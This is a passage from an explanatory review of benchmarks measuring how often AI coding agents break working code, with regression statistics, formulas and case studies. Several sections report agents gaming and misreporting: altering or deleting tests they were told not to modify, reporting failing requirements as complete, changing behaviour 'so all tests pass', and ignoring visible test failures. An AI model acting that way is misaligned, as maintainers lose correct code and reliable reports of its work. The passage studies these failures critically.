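A single bad patch can dominate the average RR, because a patch can fix only the tests that were failing but can break almost the whole suite. If 99 patches each fix one test and one patch breaks 200, the average is about −1, even though 99% of the patches were harmless. The researchers also exclude patches that don't compile, for which RR is undefined. For a user, a patch that stops a Java program from compiling has broken everything, so the exclusion probably makes agents that submit many such patches look better than they are.

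Claude Code and Codex had positive average values, while the weaker agents often introduced new test failures. A positive average was almost inevitable for an agent that repaired 93% of its bugs, because every repair fixes at least one test and breaks none. The result is better evidence about the weaker agents, whose low scores came partly from patches that broke tests and not only from patches that achieved nothing. All four agents date from 2025, and companies have since replaced the models behind them, so these numbers may not reflect current rates.

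Another measurement suggests that the 7.2% ceiling may be too low. The researchers recorded how often each agent edited all the files that the developers had changed. Codex did so most often, for 75.3% of the bugs. Claude Code therefore passed every test on at least 17% of the bugs without editing all of those files. Some of these patches may be valid alternative repairs, but others may have left related code inconsistent in ways the tests did not detect.

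### Protected tests and the models of 2026

Few results for newer models separate damage from failure to repair. The most useful are from *SWE-bench Science* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight combinations of model and harness in August 2026. Its benchmark has 119 tasks from 98 repositories of scientific software, in fields from chemistry to astronomy. The agent can run some public tests, and the grader runs private ones after the agent submits its patch.

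For each task, the researchers compute the fraction of previously passing private tests that still pass, then average these fractions over the tasks. Subtracting the average from 100% gives the mean of per-patch fractions defined above:

| Model | Protected tests broken (mean per task) | Target tests fixed (mean per task) | Tasks with every private test passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 2.5% | 53.8% | 31.9% |
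| Claude Opus 5 | 2.6% | 68.6% | 47.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3.4% | 65.8% | 42.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.7% | 70.0% | 40.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 4.3% | 52.3% | 23.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 4.8% | 38.3% | 14.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 5.1% | 57.6% | 35.3% |
| Nex N2 | 5.1% | 51.1% | 24.4% |

The models differ much more in how many target tests they fix than in how many protected tests they break. GPT-5.6 Sol fixed nearly twice as many target tests as Qwen3.5-397B, but the rates at which the two broke protected tests differ by only about one percentage point. GLM-5.2 broke the fewest protected tests, although four of the other models fixed more target tests. A model's ability to repair code is therefore at least partly separate from its ability to avoid breaking existing behaviour.

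The ranking of the models by damage means little, however. With 119 tasks, a single patch that breaks all its protected tests raises the mean by 0.84 percentage points. Three such patches would nearly equal the gap between the top and the bottom of the table.

The averages also understate the damage in tasks that have protected tests, because Xu and colleagues give a perfect preservation score to any task with no previously passing tests. If, for illustration, a quarter of the tasks had no such tests, the 2.6% for Claude Opus 5 would become 3.5% on the remaining tasks. The protected tests are the private tests that happened to pass before the repair, not an ordinary regression suite. The researchers built the private tests to check the scientific behaviour at issue in each task, so these tests could easily miss damage in a distant part of the program.

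A maintainer would still want to know how many patches broke something, but a mean of fractions can only set limits on that number. The fractions for Claude Opus 5 add up to about 3.1 over the 119 tasks, and no patch can contribute more than 1, so at least four patches caused a regression. Every private test passed on 57 tasks, so at most 62 patches caused one. The patch-level rate could be between 3% and 52%.

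Even this much is hard to find for the models that followed. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026), a benchmark presented in November 2026, tests models including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on 101 development assignments in 101 repositories and 11 programming languages. The agent starts with a short handover note in a simulated company and has to get the requirements from workplace records and from 26 colleagues, played by another language model. The assignments are much larger than ordinary repairs. The reference solutions add nearly 3,000 lines of production code on average, spread over 60 files, according to *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German report on the benchmark.

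GPT-6 Astra passed 62.9% of the target tests and completed 8 assignments, while Claude Opus 5.5 passed 63.8% and completed 7. None of the other nine models completed more than one. When the researchers supplied all the requirements at the start, GPT-6 Astra passed about 16 percentage points more of the target tests but did not complete more assignments.

Incomplete work, rather than regressions, could account for the whole gap between 63% of tests and 8% of assignments. An agent with a 63% chance of passing each of an assignment's six independent target tests would pass all six only 6% of the time, even if it broke nothing. Neither the paper's abstract nor Cornelißen's report gives a result for protected tests. Xuan does document unfinished work. Of the requirements that Claude Opus 5.5 reported as completed, 31% failed their tests (255 of 826, according to Cornelißen).

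In 15 of 94 assignments that expressly forbade changes to existing tests, agents altered or deleted test code. A grader that runs the agent's copy of the tests could therefore miss a regression, because the test that would have revealed it may have been deleted or changed to accept the wrong result. Graders need to restore the original tests before running them.

The best-known leaderboards do not report regression rates. The SWE-bench rankings omit protected-test results, as Alonso and colleagues complained. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* does not report regressions separately either, because its primary metric is the resolve rate, which combines "no regressions" with a second condition for success.

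Publishing the missing results would require no new experiments. Readers could calculate every rate in this section from a list showing, for each patch, the number of protected tests, the number of those that failed and whether all the target tests passed. If the list also named each patch's repository, they could calculate the intervals too.

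## Regression rates over a sequence of changes

A developer who keeps using an agent needs to know how often it will break something over weeks of work, as well as in a single patch. As with false alarms from flaky tests, if each patch causes a regression with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one regression in k patches is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. An agent that breaks something in 2% of its patches therefore has a 33% chance of doing so at least once in 20 patches. The formula assumes that the risk stays the same when the agent builds on its own earlier code, including its mistakes. Researchers check this assumption by running agents through long sequences of changes and testing the code after each one.

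### Working toward a later version of a project

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 tasks from 68 Python projects. In each task, an agent has to develop an earlier version of a project until it passes the tests of a later version. The projects' developers took an average of 233 days and 71 commits, or recorded changes, to get from the earlier version to the later one. The researchers chose pairs of versions that use the same outside libraries, so that one environment can run both, and kept only pairs where the later version passes at least five more tests than the earlier one.

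Two agents, normally driven by the same model, work in a loop. The "architect" studies the failing tests and the source code, then writes up to five requirements. The "programmer" reads them and edits the code. The harness runs the tests again and gives the remaining failures to the architect for the next round. The loop ends when all the tests pass or after 20 rounds.

The instructions forbid both agents to run tests. The programmer may read the test files but cannot check an edit before submitting it, so the harness finds regressions only when it runs the tests at the end of the round. Many developers let their agents run the test suite before submitting, which would probably catch some of the regressions counted in SWE-CI's rates.

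Chen and colleagues score the code after each round with a measure they call normalized change. If n tests pass now, n₀ passed at the start and n* pass in the later version, then

- a = (n − n₀) / (n* − n₀) if n ≥ n₀
- a = (n − n₀) / n₀ if n < n₀

Suppose 80 tests pass at the start and the goal is 100. If 90 tests pass later, the score is 10/20 = 0.5, and if 76 pass, it is −4/80 = −0.05. A score of 1 means the agents have reached the goal, and −1 means they have broken every test that passed at the start.

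Because the two cases have different denominators, a regression's effect on the score depends on when it happens. Losing four tests at the start lowers the score by 0.05, but losing four after reaching 90 lowers it from 0.5 to 0.3.

A more serious limitation for studying regressions is that n is a net count. If an agent fixes ten failing tests and breaks five working ones in the same round, 85 tests pass and the score is 0.25. An agent that fixes five and breaks none gets the same score. Nashid and colleagues' "regression reduction" has the same weakness.

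The main score of the benchmark, EvoScore, is a weighted average of the normalized change over N rounds:

EvoScore = (γa₁ + γ²a₂ + … + γᴺa_N) / (γ + γ² + … + γᴺ).

When γ is greater than 1, later rounds count for more. Suppose agent A scores 0.5 in each of three rounds, while agent B scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. With γ = 1, B has the higher average, 0.6 against 0.5. With γ = 2, the weights are 2, 4 and 8, and B's average drops to 0.47, below A's. If the goal was 20 additional tests, B must have broken at least six tests in each of the last two rounds, so the higher γ penalizes an agent that loses its early gains.

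Chen and colleagues present EvoScore as a measure of how maintainable the agents' code is, reasoning that poor early design makes later rounds harder. But a low score could also come from a weak model that makes slow progress on code of any quality. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have had to give the same later requirements to agents that started from the developers' code.

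### Tasks without a single regression

Chen and colleagues measure regressions directly with the zero-regression rate, the share of tasks in which no passing test ever breaks. Most of the 20 models have a rate below 0.25, and only two, both from the Claude Opus series, exceed 0.5. The rate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 0.76, according to State of AI's *SWE-CI Benchmark*, a web summary of an earlier edition with 18 models. With 100 tasks, chance could easily move a rate by eight or nine percentage points, but it is very unlikely to explain the gap between 0.25 and 0.76.

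This measure is strict because a task fails even if the agents repair the broken test in the next round. As with the patch-level rate, the number of broken tests makes no difference. A developer who replaces an old module in two stages might also deliberately leave a test failing after the first.

The measure also favours models that finish early, because they have fewer rounds in which to break something. Chen and colleagues report that stronger models often finish before the limit, while weaker ones tend to use all their rounds. If every round carried a 5% risk of a regression, an agent that always finished in five rounds would have a zero-regression rate of 77%, while one that always needed all 20 would have a rate of 36%. Shorter runs may therefore explain part of the Claude Opus models' lead.

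Three online summaries wrongly claim that 75% of the models break working code: jasonmoon-dev's *Alibaba's SWE-CI Study* (2026), Noqta's *New SWE-CI Benchmark Reveals 75% of AI Coding Agents Break Working Code* (2026) and State of AI's summary. The 75% is a share of tasks. A model with a zero-regression rate of 0.25 broke something in 75% of its tasks, and most models did so in a larger share. Probably every model broke something at least once, since even Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 24% of its tasks. jasonmoon-dev also describes the work as a 233-day study of agents, but 233 days is the average time between the two versions in the projects' histories.

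*SWE-CI* (2026), a blog post with the same name as the benchmark, applies the 75% to individual rounds instead. If each round had an independent 75% chance of a regression, an agent would get through five rounds without one in only about one task in a thousand. Also assuming independence, a zero-regression rate of 0.25 over 20 rounds implies a regression in about 6.7% of rounds, or 13% if a typical task takes ten. Engineer's Codex's *Most Coding Agents Break 75%+ of Their Own Fixes Over Time* states in its summary that most models caused regressions on at least 75% of tasks, although its headline presents the figure as a share of fixes.

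Chen and colleagues also found that regressions became more frequent in later rounds for 12 of the 20 models and smaller for 11. These trends are too weak to need an explanation, although the blog post attributes them to trial and error, with each attempt doing less damage while the total grows. If each model were equally likely to go either way, regressions would become more frequent for 12 or more models 25% of the time, and smaller for 11 or more 41% of the time. The models also worked on the same tasks, so they provide less evidence than 20 independent observations would.

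Even a clear increase in the regression rate from round to round would be hard to interpret, because easy tasks end early and later rounds come mostly from hard ones. The rate could therefore rise without any change in how carefully the agent works.

### Twenty requests in separate conversations

In SWE-CI, the architect gets a list of failures after every round, whereas Cuadron and Gupta's benchmark, BOBA-bench, gives agents no feedback on their work. Its 280 chains of 20 requests come mostly from small projects. The median project has about 420 lines of code at the start of its first chain, and the developers' patches for a median chain add about 2,200 lines. A typical request has two target tests and 45 protected ones. Of the requests after the first in each chain, 73% use a function, class or module that an earlier request introduced.

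The agent starts each request in a new conversation containing general instructions and one written specification. The repository is as the previous request left it, but the agent has no memory of earlier conversations and does not know that the request is part of a chain. It can edit the code and run tests, and it submits when it considers the request finished. The agent does not see the grader's results, and the next specification follows whether or not the submission passed.

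This resembles a team that opens a new session for each request and does not check the results. The agent can learn what earlier requests were meant to achieve only from the code and the project's history.

Cuadron and Gupta ran ten models on every chain, with eight attempts each, and report three main measures:

- pass@1 is the share of attempts whose final code passes every hidden test in the chain.
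- Strict pass@1 also requires that each request passed its own tests when the agent submitted it, and that no passing test ever broke.
- The regression rate is the share of attempts in which a passing test broke at any point, including those where the agent later repaired it.

The regression rate and SWE-CI's zero-regression rate would add up to 100% on the same runs. Attempts that fail the strict standard without a regression nearly always contain a silent miss, which is a request that the agent submits as finished although its target tests fail. The last column of the table shows these attempts, including a few that never reached a final state.

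| Model | pass@1 | Strict pass@1 | Regression rate | Not strictly complete, but no regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 55.8% | 22.9% | 21.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.6% | 50.5% | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2% | 38.7% | 35.1% | 26.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 51.5% | 38.2% | 40.5% | 21.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.2% | 39.8% | 30.1% | 30.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 33.7% | 42.8% | 23.5% |
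| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2% | 27.5% | 42.4% | 30.1% |

Models with similar completion rates can differ in how they fail. Claude Fable 5 and GLM-5.3 complete almost the same share of chains, but Fable 5 breaks something in a larger share, by 10 percentage points, while GLM-5.3 more often leaves a request unfinished without breaking anything. Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 have the same value in the last column, so the difference between their strict scores comes entirely from chains with regressions.

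The models at the two ends of the table have clearly different regression rates. On the first attempt alone, the 95% interval is 16% to 26% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 38% to 51% for Kimi K3. Many of the models in between have overlapping intervals. Cuadron and Gupta calculated these intervals by sampling whole repositories.

Across the ten models, pass@1 is 10 to 15 points higher than strict pass@1. In the chains that account for this gap, the agent missed or broke something and later fixed it without being told about the mistake. Testing only the final code would not have revealed any regressions among these mistakes.

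All ten models in BOBA-bench kept at least 57% of their chains free of regressions, while most models in SWE-CI did so for fewer than 25% of their tasks. BOBA-bench uses newer models, but they may account for only part of the difference, because its projects are also smaller and its agents can run tests.

The harness can also change the regression rate. The main results come from mini-SWE-agent, which provides only a command line. Cuadron and Gupta also ran four of the models on 58 of the chains with three other harnesses, and none of these harnesses completed more chains than mini-SWE-agent. GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller relative of GLM-5.3, had a regression rate of 26% with mini-SWE-agent and between 36% and 62% with the other harnesses.

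### Single requests and requests within a chain

Cuadron and Gupta also gave the models single requests that started from code that had passed all the hidden tests up to that point. The models completed about 95% of them, and it made little difference whether the developers or the agent had written the earlier code. Within the chains, however, Claude Opus 4.8 completed only 66% of individual requests and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 84%, with the other models in between.

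Much of this gap comes from the grader's definition of completion. If an agent misses a request, the failing tests carry over to the next request, and they must also pass for that request to count as complete. Until the agent fixes the old mistake, every later request is marked incomplete, even if the agent does all the new work correctly.

New failures are much less common. In the first attempts of all ten models, the agents missed one of a request's own tests or broke a protected test in 4,787 of 55,545 requests (8.6%). About 26% of requests counted as incomplete, so roughly two-thirds of the incomplete ones had only inherited failures.

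A new-failure rate of 8.6% is still higher than the 5% of single requests that failed from verified code. One reason is that requests fail more often when they build on an undetected mistake. Selection probably contributes too. To compare the agents' own code with the developers', the researchers needed starting points where the agent had completed every earlier request, with retries if necessary, which would tend to leave out the chains the agent found hardest.

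In chains with no earlier misses or regressions, most models failed only about 3% to 6% of requests. This agrees well with the results from verified code. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time has a 36% chance of completing all of 20 independent requests, which is close to the average strict pass@1 of 39%. An agent can therefore look reliable on single requests and still fail most chains, even if its ability doesn't decline along the way.

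### From a chain to a single patch

Turning the formula at the start of this section around gives the risk per request that a chain's regression rate R implies:

p = 1 − (1 − R)^(1/20).

The implied regression rate per request is 1 − 0.771^(1/20), or about 1.3%, for Claude Opus 5.5 and 1 − 0.572^(1/20), or about 2.8%, for Kimi K3. At these rates, Claude Opus 5.5 would break something about once in 77 requests and Kimi K3 about once in 36. The difference of 1.5 percentage points per request grows to 20 points over a chain.

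To have an 80% chance of detecting such a small difference from single patches, researchers would need roughly 1,500 independent patches from each model, three times the number of tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

The calculation assumes that regressions are independent, which can be checked against Cuadron and Gupta's counts. In the first attempts, the agents broke a protected test in 1,403 of the 55,545 requests, a patch-level regression rate of 2.5%. If these regressions had fallen at random, about 40% of the chains would have contained at least one. Only 35% did, because some chains contained several. The formula therefore slightly underestimates the risk per request, but it is a reasonable approximation.

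In 1,153 of those 1,403 requests, the agent passed every test for the new behaviour but broke something else. The agent broke a protected test 2.2% of the time when the request's own tests all passed, and 6.9% of the time when at least one failed. A developer who tries out the requested feature before accepting a patch would therefore reject some of the riskier patches but miss most of the regressions. The broken test usually belonged to an earlier request in the same chain, so the agent could not run it.

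The risk of a first failure, whether a miss or a regression, changes only moderately along the chain. For Claude Opus 4.8, it rose from 5.8% per request in the first five requests to 7.4% in the last five. GPT-6 Astra's risk rose more, from 3.3% to 6.7%. Cuadron and Gupta found that assuming a constant risk for each model still predicts its strict pass@1 to within three percentage points. Most of the decline over a chain therefore comes from repeated exposure to a similar risk, although none of the ten models had a lower risk at the end than at the start.

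### Repeated attempts at the same chain

Independence is a much worse assumption for repeated attempts at the same chain. If an agent had a 51% chance of completing any chain and its attempts were independent, at least one of eight would succeed 99.7% of the time. On average, models completed only 71% of chains at least once in eight attempts, a measure known as pass@8. For Claude Opus 4.8, the same calculation gives 98%, but the actual figure was 60%. Each model has a substantial group of chains that it almost never completes.

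Repeated attempts help some models more than others. In an average attempt, GPT-6 Astra completes 53% of chains and GLM-5.3 completes 51%. Over eight attempts, GPT-6 Astra completes 64% of chains at least once and GLM-5.3 completes 76%. GPT-6 Astra tends to fail on the same chains each time, while GLM-5.3's failures depend more on chance. A team could benefit from the extra successes only if it could reliably tell which attempt was right.

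The models also tend to succeed and fail on the same chains. On their first attempts, all ten models failed 44 of the 280 chains and completed another 46. If the models had failed independently, each at its own rate, the expected numbers would have been 0.2 and 0.3. When two models both failed a chain, they first failed at the same request in 45% of cases, compared with an expected 5% if their failures were independent. Nineteen chains remained unsolved after 80 attempts by the ten models.

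These results suggest that much of the risk lies in particular requests. This is compatible with the roughly constant risk along a chain, because the difficult requests may be spread fairly evenly over the 20 positions. A second model is a poor backup for the first, because it is likely to fail on the same requests.

Faulty tests could also cause shared failures. Cuadron and Gupta had a language model re-examine suspicious-looking failures, and it attributed 795 of the 4,787 failures to hidden tests that were stricter than the specification or conflicted with it.

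Some evidence counts against blaming these failures on flaws in the benchmark. For 4,614 of the 4,787 failures, another model or another attempt had passed the same request from a correct starting point, which means few of the requests were impossible. Before publication, the researchers also removed 14 chains whose tests depended on how the developers had implemented an earlier request. But language models wrote and audited the specifications, and a planned human review is not complete, so the share of failures caused by flaws in the benchmark remains uncertain.

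### Counting breakages against repairs

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures regressions relative to the useful work an agent does. It follows seven projects in five programming languages from one release to another and groups the developers' commits into 98 milestones. Each milestone becomes available once the agent has finished those it depends on, and the agent builds on its own earlier code. The average milestone has 17 target tests and 6,218 protected tests.

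With so many protected tests, the test-level regression rate would be close to zero for almost any agent. Deng and colleagues instead calculate what they call precision, which is roughly the share of changed test results that are improvements:

precision = (fixed + 1) / (fixed + broken + 1).

The added 1 avoids division by zero when the agent changes nothing. An agent that fixes ten tests and breaks five has a precision of 11/16, or 69%, while one that fixes five and breaks none has a precision of 100%. SWE-CI's normalized change gives these two agents the same score. An average milestone has 17 target tests. An agent that fixes all of them and breaks 17 protected tests has a precision of 51%, although it broke only 0.27% of the protected tests.

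The results for 15 combinations of model and harness ranged from 12.7% for GPT-5.2-Codex to 37.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code. These values are not comparable with the regression rates from BOBA-bench, because precision depends on how many tests there are to fix in a milestone. An agent that submits an empty patch also has a precision of 100%, so Deng and colleagues combine precision with recall, the share of target tests that the agent fixes. GPT-5.2 fixed more of the target tests than Gemini 3 Pro (a recall of 46% against 33%) but broke more tests relative to the number it fixed (a precision of 21% against 25%).

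In BOBA-bench, Cuadron and Gupta count a regression once, at the request where the test breaks. But Deng and colleagues take each milestone's protected tests from the developers' history, so a test that breaks early and stays broken probably lowers the precision of every later milestone that includes it. They also trace each broken test through the later milestones until it passes again or the run ends. This shows how long a regression lasts, which a rate per patch or per chain does not.

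When Deng and colleagues add up the results over a run, recall grows almost steadily but precision levels off. They conclude that agents can still build new features but cannot stop regressions from accumulating. This describes the code fairly, but it does not establish that agents cause new regressions more often toward the end of a run, because precision could level off in the same way if old damage continued to count.

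The benchmark is also too small to rank similar models reliably. Cuadron and Gupta calculated that only 9 of the 105 possible pairs of configurations differ significantly in the share of milestones they fully resolve, and that none of these pairs is within the top five. Cuadron and Gupta built a rival benchmark, so they have an interest in this comparison, and a test on the results for individual milestones might find significant differences between more pairs. But all 98 milestones come from seven projects, so the real uncertainty is probably larger than they calculated.

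## Why agents break behaviour they were not asked to change

Test results show how often agents break working code, but finding out why requires looking at their edits and the steps that led to them. Cuadron and Gupta had GPT-5.6 Sol assign one of 17 labels to each of the 4,787 new failures from the first attempts in BOBA-bench. For each failure, they gave the model the specification, the agent's edits, a condensed record of the run, the failing tests and the developers' patch. The table groups these labels.

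| Label | First failure in a chain | Later failures | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 44.0% | 19.3% | 27.8% |
| Part of the specification missing | 10.6% | 15.9% | 14.1% |
| Wrong logic | 10.6% | 10.6% | 10.6% |
| New code not connected to the part that should use it | 5.4% | 7.7% | 6.9% |
| Other mistakes by the agent | 3.6% | 4.9% | 4.4% |
| Suspected fault in the benchmark | 24.3% | 38.0% | 33.3% |
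| No label | 1.6% | 3.6% | 2.9% |

The first failure in a chain is the most informative because every earlier request had passed and the agent had inherited no damage. Claude Fable 5.1 re-ran the tests for 1,733 failures that GPT-5.6 Sol had attributed to the benchmark or left unlabelled. It confirmed the 795 test faults mentioned earlier and attributed 743 failures to the agent, including 157 regressions. With these corrections, regressions make up 48% of first failures and 31% of all failures.

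Nobody has checked these labels with a second judge or a human. In an earlier set of failures from the same benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 both labelled 275 cases and agreed on 55% of them. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, which the statistic kappa corrects for:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa was 0.47, which implies that the judges would have agreed on about 15% of cases by chance. They achieved a little under half of the possible improvement over chance, so individual labels are only a rough guide.

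However, the size of the regression group depends only on test results, not on the judges. In those results, 44.4% of first failures broke at least one protected test (95% interval 39% to 50%). But "regression" describes a result, so even a perfectly reliable label would not explain why the agent broke something. Individual cases and comparisons between experimental conditions are better evidence of causes.

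### Code that depends on the edit

The simplest explanation is that the agent changes what a function returns, accepts or writes without looking at the code that relies on it. In the date example, the agent edited `parse_date` and never opened the file containing `due_label`.

*SWE-Hub* (Baidu's Qianfan Team, 2026) describes a system that deliberately creates faults of this type as practice tasks for agents. One part, Bug Agent, damages a working project so that the symptom appears far from the changed code. Two of its examples can help sort real regressions.

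In a contract violation, one component stops doing something that another component relies on. After CodeStory's patch, for example, Django wrote session data that the old decoding function could not read. An agent that searches for calls to the function it edited will find `due_label` in the date example, but it may miss the Django decoder. The decoder reads data that the edited function writes, but neither function has to refer to the other.

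In a configuration-driven change, the program misbehaves only under certain settings. Suppose an agent changes `parse_date` to read its date format from a settings file, and the file for one country has the day and month in the wrong order. Every caller still works with the default settings, so the agent would not find the error by reading the callers. It would have to run the program with that country's settings.

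The Qianfan Team injects these faults deliberately, so they show what a remote regression can look like but not how often agents cause one. In BOBA-bench, 624 of the 731 first failures that broke a protected test broke one that an earlier request had added or changed. The nearest such request was typically three requests back, and in 35% of these regressions it was at least five back. Agents therefore often break behaviour from several requests earlier, although the code involved may be right next to the edit.

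Most of these projects start out small enough for an agent to read in a few commands, so the dependent code was probably not hard to find. Some of these regressions must have another cause. In at least one case, the agent looked at the behaviour, considered whether to preserve it and decided that it did not have to.

### Behaviour that seems free to change

This case comes from cleo, a Python library for building command-line programs. Request 8 in the chain asked for three decorators, which are markers that a programmer places above a function to change how the program treats it. One decorator was for commands, one for their arguments and one for their options. Even on its own, an argument or option decorator had to register the function as a command. In simplified form:

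```python
# Request 8: one decorator is enough to register "greet"
@app.argument("name")
def greet(): ...

# Request 9: the decorators must also work together
@app.command("greet")
@app.argument("name")
def greet(): ...
```

GPT-5.6 Sol completed request 8 correctly but, as usual in BOBA-bench, started request 9 with no memory of it. The specification for request 9 described how the argument and option decorators contribute information and the command decorator completes the registration, but it didn't mention a decorator used alone.

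Before editing, the agent considered the risk of a regression and looked for "any prior compatibility expectations", including for decorators used alone. The project's history showed that the decorators had been introduced in the latest commit, which was the agent's own work on request 8, but the agent concluded that there was "no earlier decorator contract to preserve". It rewrote the argument and option decorators so that they only stored information for the command decorator to collect.

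The agent then checked the stacked form, saw all 41 visible application tests pass and submitted its work after 15 model calls. The new hidden test also passed, but two of the 197 protected tests failed because a function with only an argument or option decorator was no longer registered.

A maintainer might reasonably redesign a feature that is one day old and has no users. The agent wrongly treated the code's age as evidence that nobody needed its behaviour. Project history records when code was added, but it may not record who asked for it or what they expected.

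The specification also made the mistake easy to make. Five of the ten models failed the same two tests on their first attempts. Claude Opus 4.8 failed them in all eight of its attempts, but Claude Opus 5.5 never did, so the information provided was enough to avoid the regression.

Agents can also rely too much on outdated expectations. In lkml, a Python library for the data-modelling language LookML, requests 2 and 3 established that a name in the output should have no colon after it, but two older tests in the repository still required the colon. Cuadron and Gupta hide the updated versions of such tests and instruct agents not to modify tests, so the outdated ones stayed in place.

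Request 4 asked Claude Fable 5 for a new method and did not mention the colon. The agent added the method, ran the visible tests and saw the two outdated ones fail. It confirmed that they had failed before its edits and noted that they were outside its task. It still added the colon "so all tests pass". It reported 87 passing tests, but two hidden tests from requests 2 and 3 now failed.

The other nine models passed request 4 on their first attempts, and Claude Fable 5 passed it in five of its eight. The trap is partly a product of the benchmark, because in an ordinary project whoever changed the output would probably have updated the tests. Both cases illustrate how such mistakes happen, but Cuadron and Gupta chose them for their clarity, so they can't be used to estimate how common the mistakes are.

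### Hidden and visible tests

Broader counts also suggest that agents mainly break behaviour they have no test for. GPT-5.6 Sol's regression label covers 1,251 failures in which a protected test broke. In 1,111 of these, the agent broke a hidden test from an earlier request in the same chain. In another 126, it broke only tests from the original repository.

Agents could run the original repository's tests, and they usually did. Cuadron and Gupta checked 600 requests, half of which had failed the hidden tests, from earlier runs with five models. The agents had run the repository's tests in 85% of the failed requests and 80% of the successful ones.

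Visible tests may prevent fewer regressions than the roughly nine in ten this comparison suggests, because the two groups of tests also differ in the code they cover. Tests from earlier requests cover recently changed parts of a project, which later requests often build on. Many original tests may cover code that no request in the chain touches, and these would rarely break even if the agents couldn't see them.

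The number of tests doesn't explain the difference. On average, about 42 of the 102 tests the grader ran for a request had been target tests of earlier requests, yet most of the regressions involved such tests.

A fair comparison would test agents on the same tasks with the same tests, hidden in one condition and visible in the other. When Cuadron and Gupta left the tests of accepted requests in the repository, two models' success rates on the next request rose by four to five percentage points, although the tests also revealed names and conventions that the next request assumed. Visible tests may therefore help somewhat to protect existing behaviour, but much less than it appears from the raw counts.

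Agents may also break behaviour partly because they no longer have their earlier instructions. In other runs, Cuadron and Gupta kept one conversation open for the whole chain, so the agent still had those instructions. The table shows the share of first attempts in which every request passed when the agent submitted it.

| Model | New conversation for each request | One conversation for the chain |
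|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 36.4% | 65.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36.1% | 52.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 32.9% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.5% | 43.9% |

Every model scored 11 to 29 points higher with one conversation. This is consistent with agents breaking old behaviour because they no longer know that somebody asked for it. But Cuadron and Gupta caution that results from the two kinds of run are not interchangeable, and the percentages reflect unfinished requests as well as regressions.

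In a more direct experiment, they restored the code to its state after a missed request and gave the next request either in the same conversation or in a new one. Starting a new conversation changed the failure rate by only −1 to +4 points for the three models tested. However, the experiment counted only failures of the new request's own tests, so it cannot show whether forgetting earlier requests causes regressions.

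### Deleting code that the program still needs

A repair sometimes requires an agent to remove old code, and the agent may misjudge what the rest of the program still uses. *RepoClean* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 200 tasks from 34 Python projects. It put code that the developers had deleted over the years back into a current version, alongside the existing code, and kept a task only if the old code made at least one passing test file fail.

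The agents were told that the repository contained remnants of old implementations. They had to remove these and keep anything the current version still needed. The ideal solution deletes an average of 257 lines across 16 files.

In 113 of the tasks, at least one test file still passed at the start, so a regression could be detected. Seven models attempted each of these tasks, giving 791 runs. In 115 runs, or 14.5%, the agent broke a test file that had been passing. In 72 of those 115 runs, the agent also repaired at least one failing file.

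One of the failures involved explainshell, a program that explains shell commands. Kimi K3 deleted a method that the current version still required, then wrote a test to check that the method was gone. That test passed, but a validation test that called the method failed.

The agent's decision was wrong, and its test checked only that the agent had carried out that decision. To detect the mistake, the agent would have needed to test what the program does for its users, or at least search for remaining calls to the method.

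The 14.5% is not a good estimate for ordinary repairs, because the agents' whole task here was to delete code. When Yuan and colleagues replaced the clean-up instructions with a general request to fix the repository, the share of old code that three models removed fell by 28 to 37 percentage points on a subset of 40 tasks. Agents that delete less have fewer chances to delete something important, so this cause is probably less common when they repair a reported fault.

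The agents also could not run the existing tests most likely to reveal a regression. Yuan and colleagues removed every test file that they used for grading, including all the files that had passed on the clean version of the project. The agents could still write their own tests.

Some regressions may come from half-finished changes that the agent would have completed or reversed with more time. About a third of the 1,201 unsuccessful runs across the full benchmark reached the 60-minute limit, and the harness graded whatever edits existed at that moment. This explanation is less likely for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, because almost all of their unsuccessful runs ended with a submission.

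### Checks that repeat the agent's mistake

Kimi K3's test is an extreme example of a common weakness. An agent that misunderstands what the program should do can write the same misunderstanding into both its code and its test, so the test passes even though the code is wrong.

In BOBA-bench, agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions. Requests failed the hidden tests 8.6% of the time overall, and 8.3% of the time when the agent's last local test run had passed. Of the failed requests, 59% followed a passing local run. Together, these figures imply a failure rate of about 9% for requests without a passing last run. A passing local run is therefore weak evidence that the submitted code is correct.

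Testing can still prevent regressions, because an agent that sees a local test fail can fix the mistake before submitting. In the sample of 600 requests, agents saw a test fail during 62% of the requests they eventually completed, and most of those runs ended with passing tests. Some of these failures probably came from new damage that the agents repaired before submitting, although others were present at the start. The grader checks only the submitted code, so its results cannot show how many regressions the agents' tests prevented.

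Agents also sometimes ignore test failures that appear in their own output before they submit. In at least 43 of the 300 failed requests in the sample (about one in seven), a test that later failed in grading had appeared in the agent's own test output, and the agent's last mention of that test still reported a failure. The true share could be higher, because agents often print only a summary of their test results.

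A model that writes tests before seeing the code might avoid copying the code's mistakes into them. Cuadron and Gupta had four models write test suites from the specifications alone, then ran the suites on the developers' correct code. Depending on the model, that code passed only 30% to 56% of the suites. The suites often required details that the developers had handled differently.

There was also a trade-off between accepting correct code and catching mistakes. Claude Fable 5's test suites accepted the correct code most often but caught only 13% of wrong implementations. GLM-5.2's suites caught 84% but accepted the correct code just 42% of the time. The 13% and 84% figures are very uncertain because they come from only 7 and 20 repositories, respectively.

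### Models as reviewers

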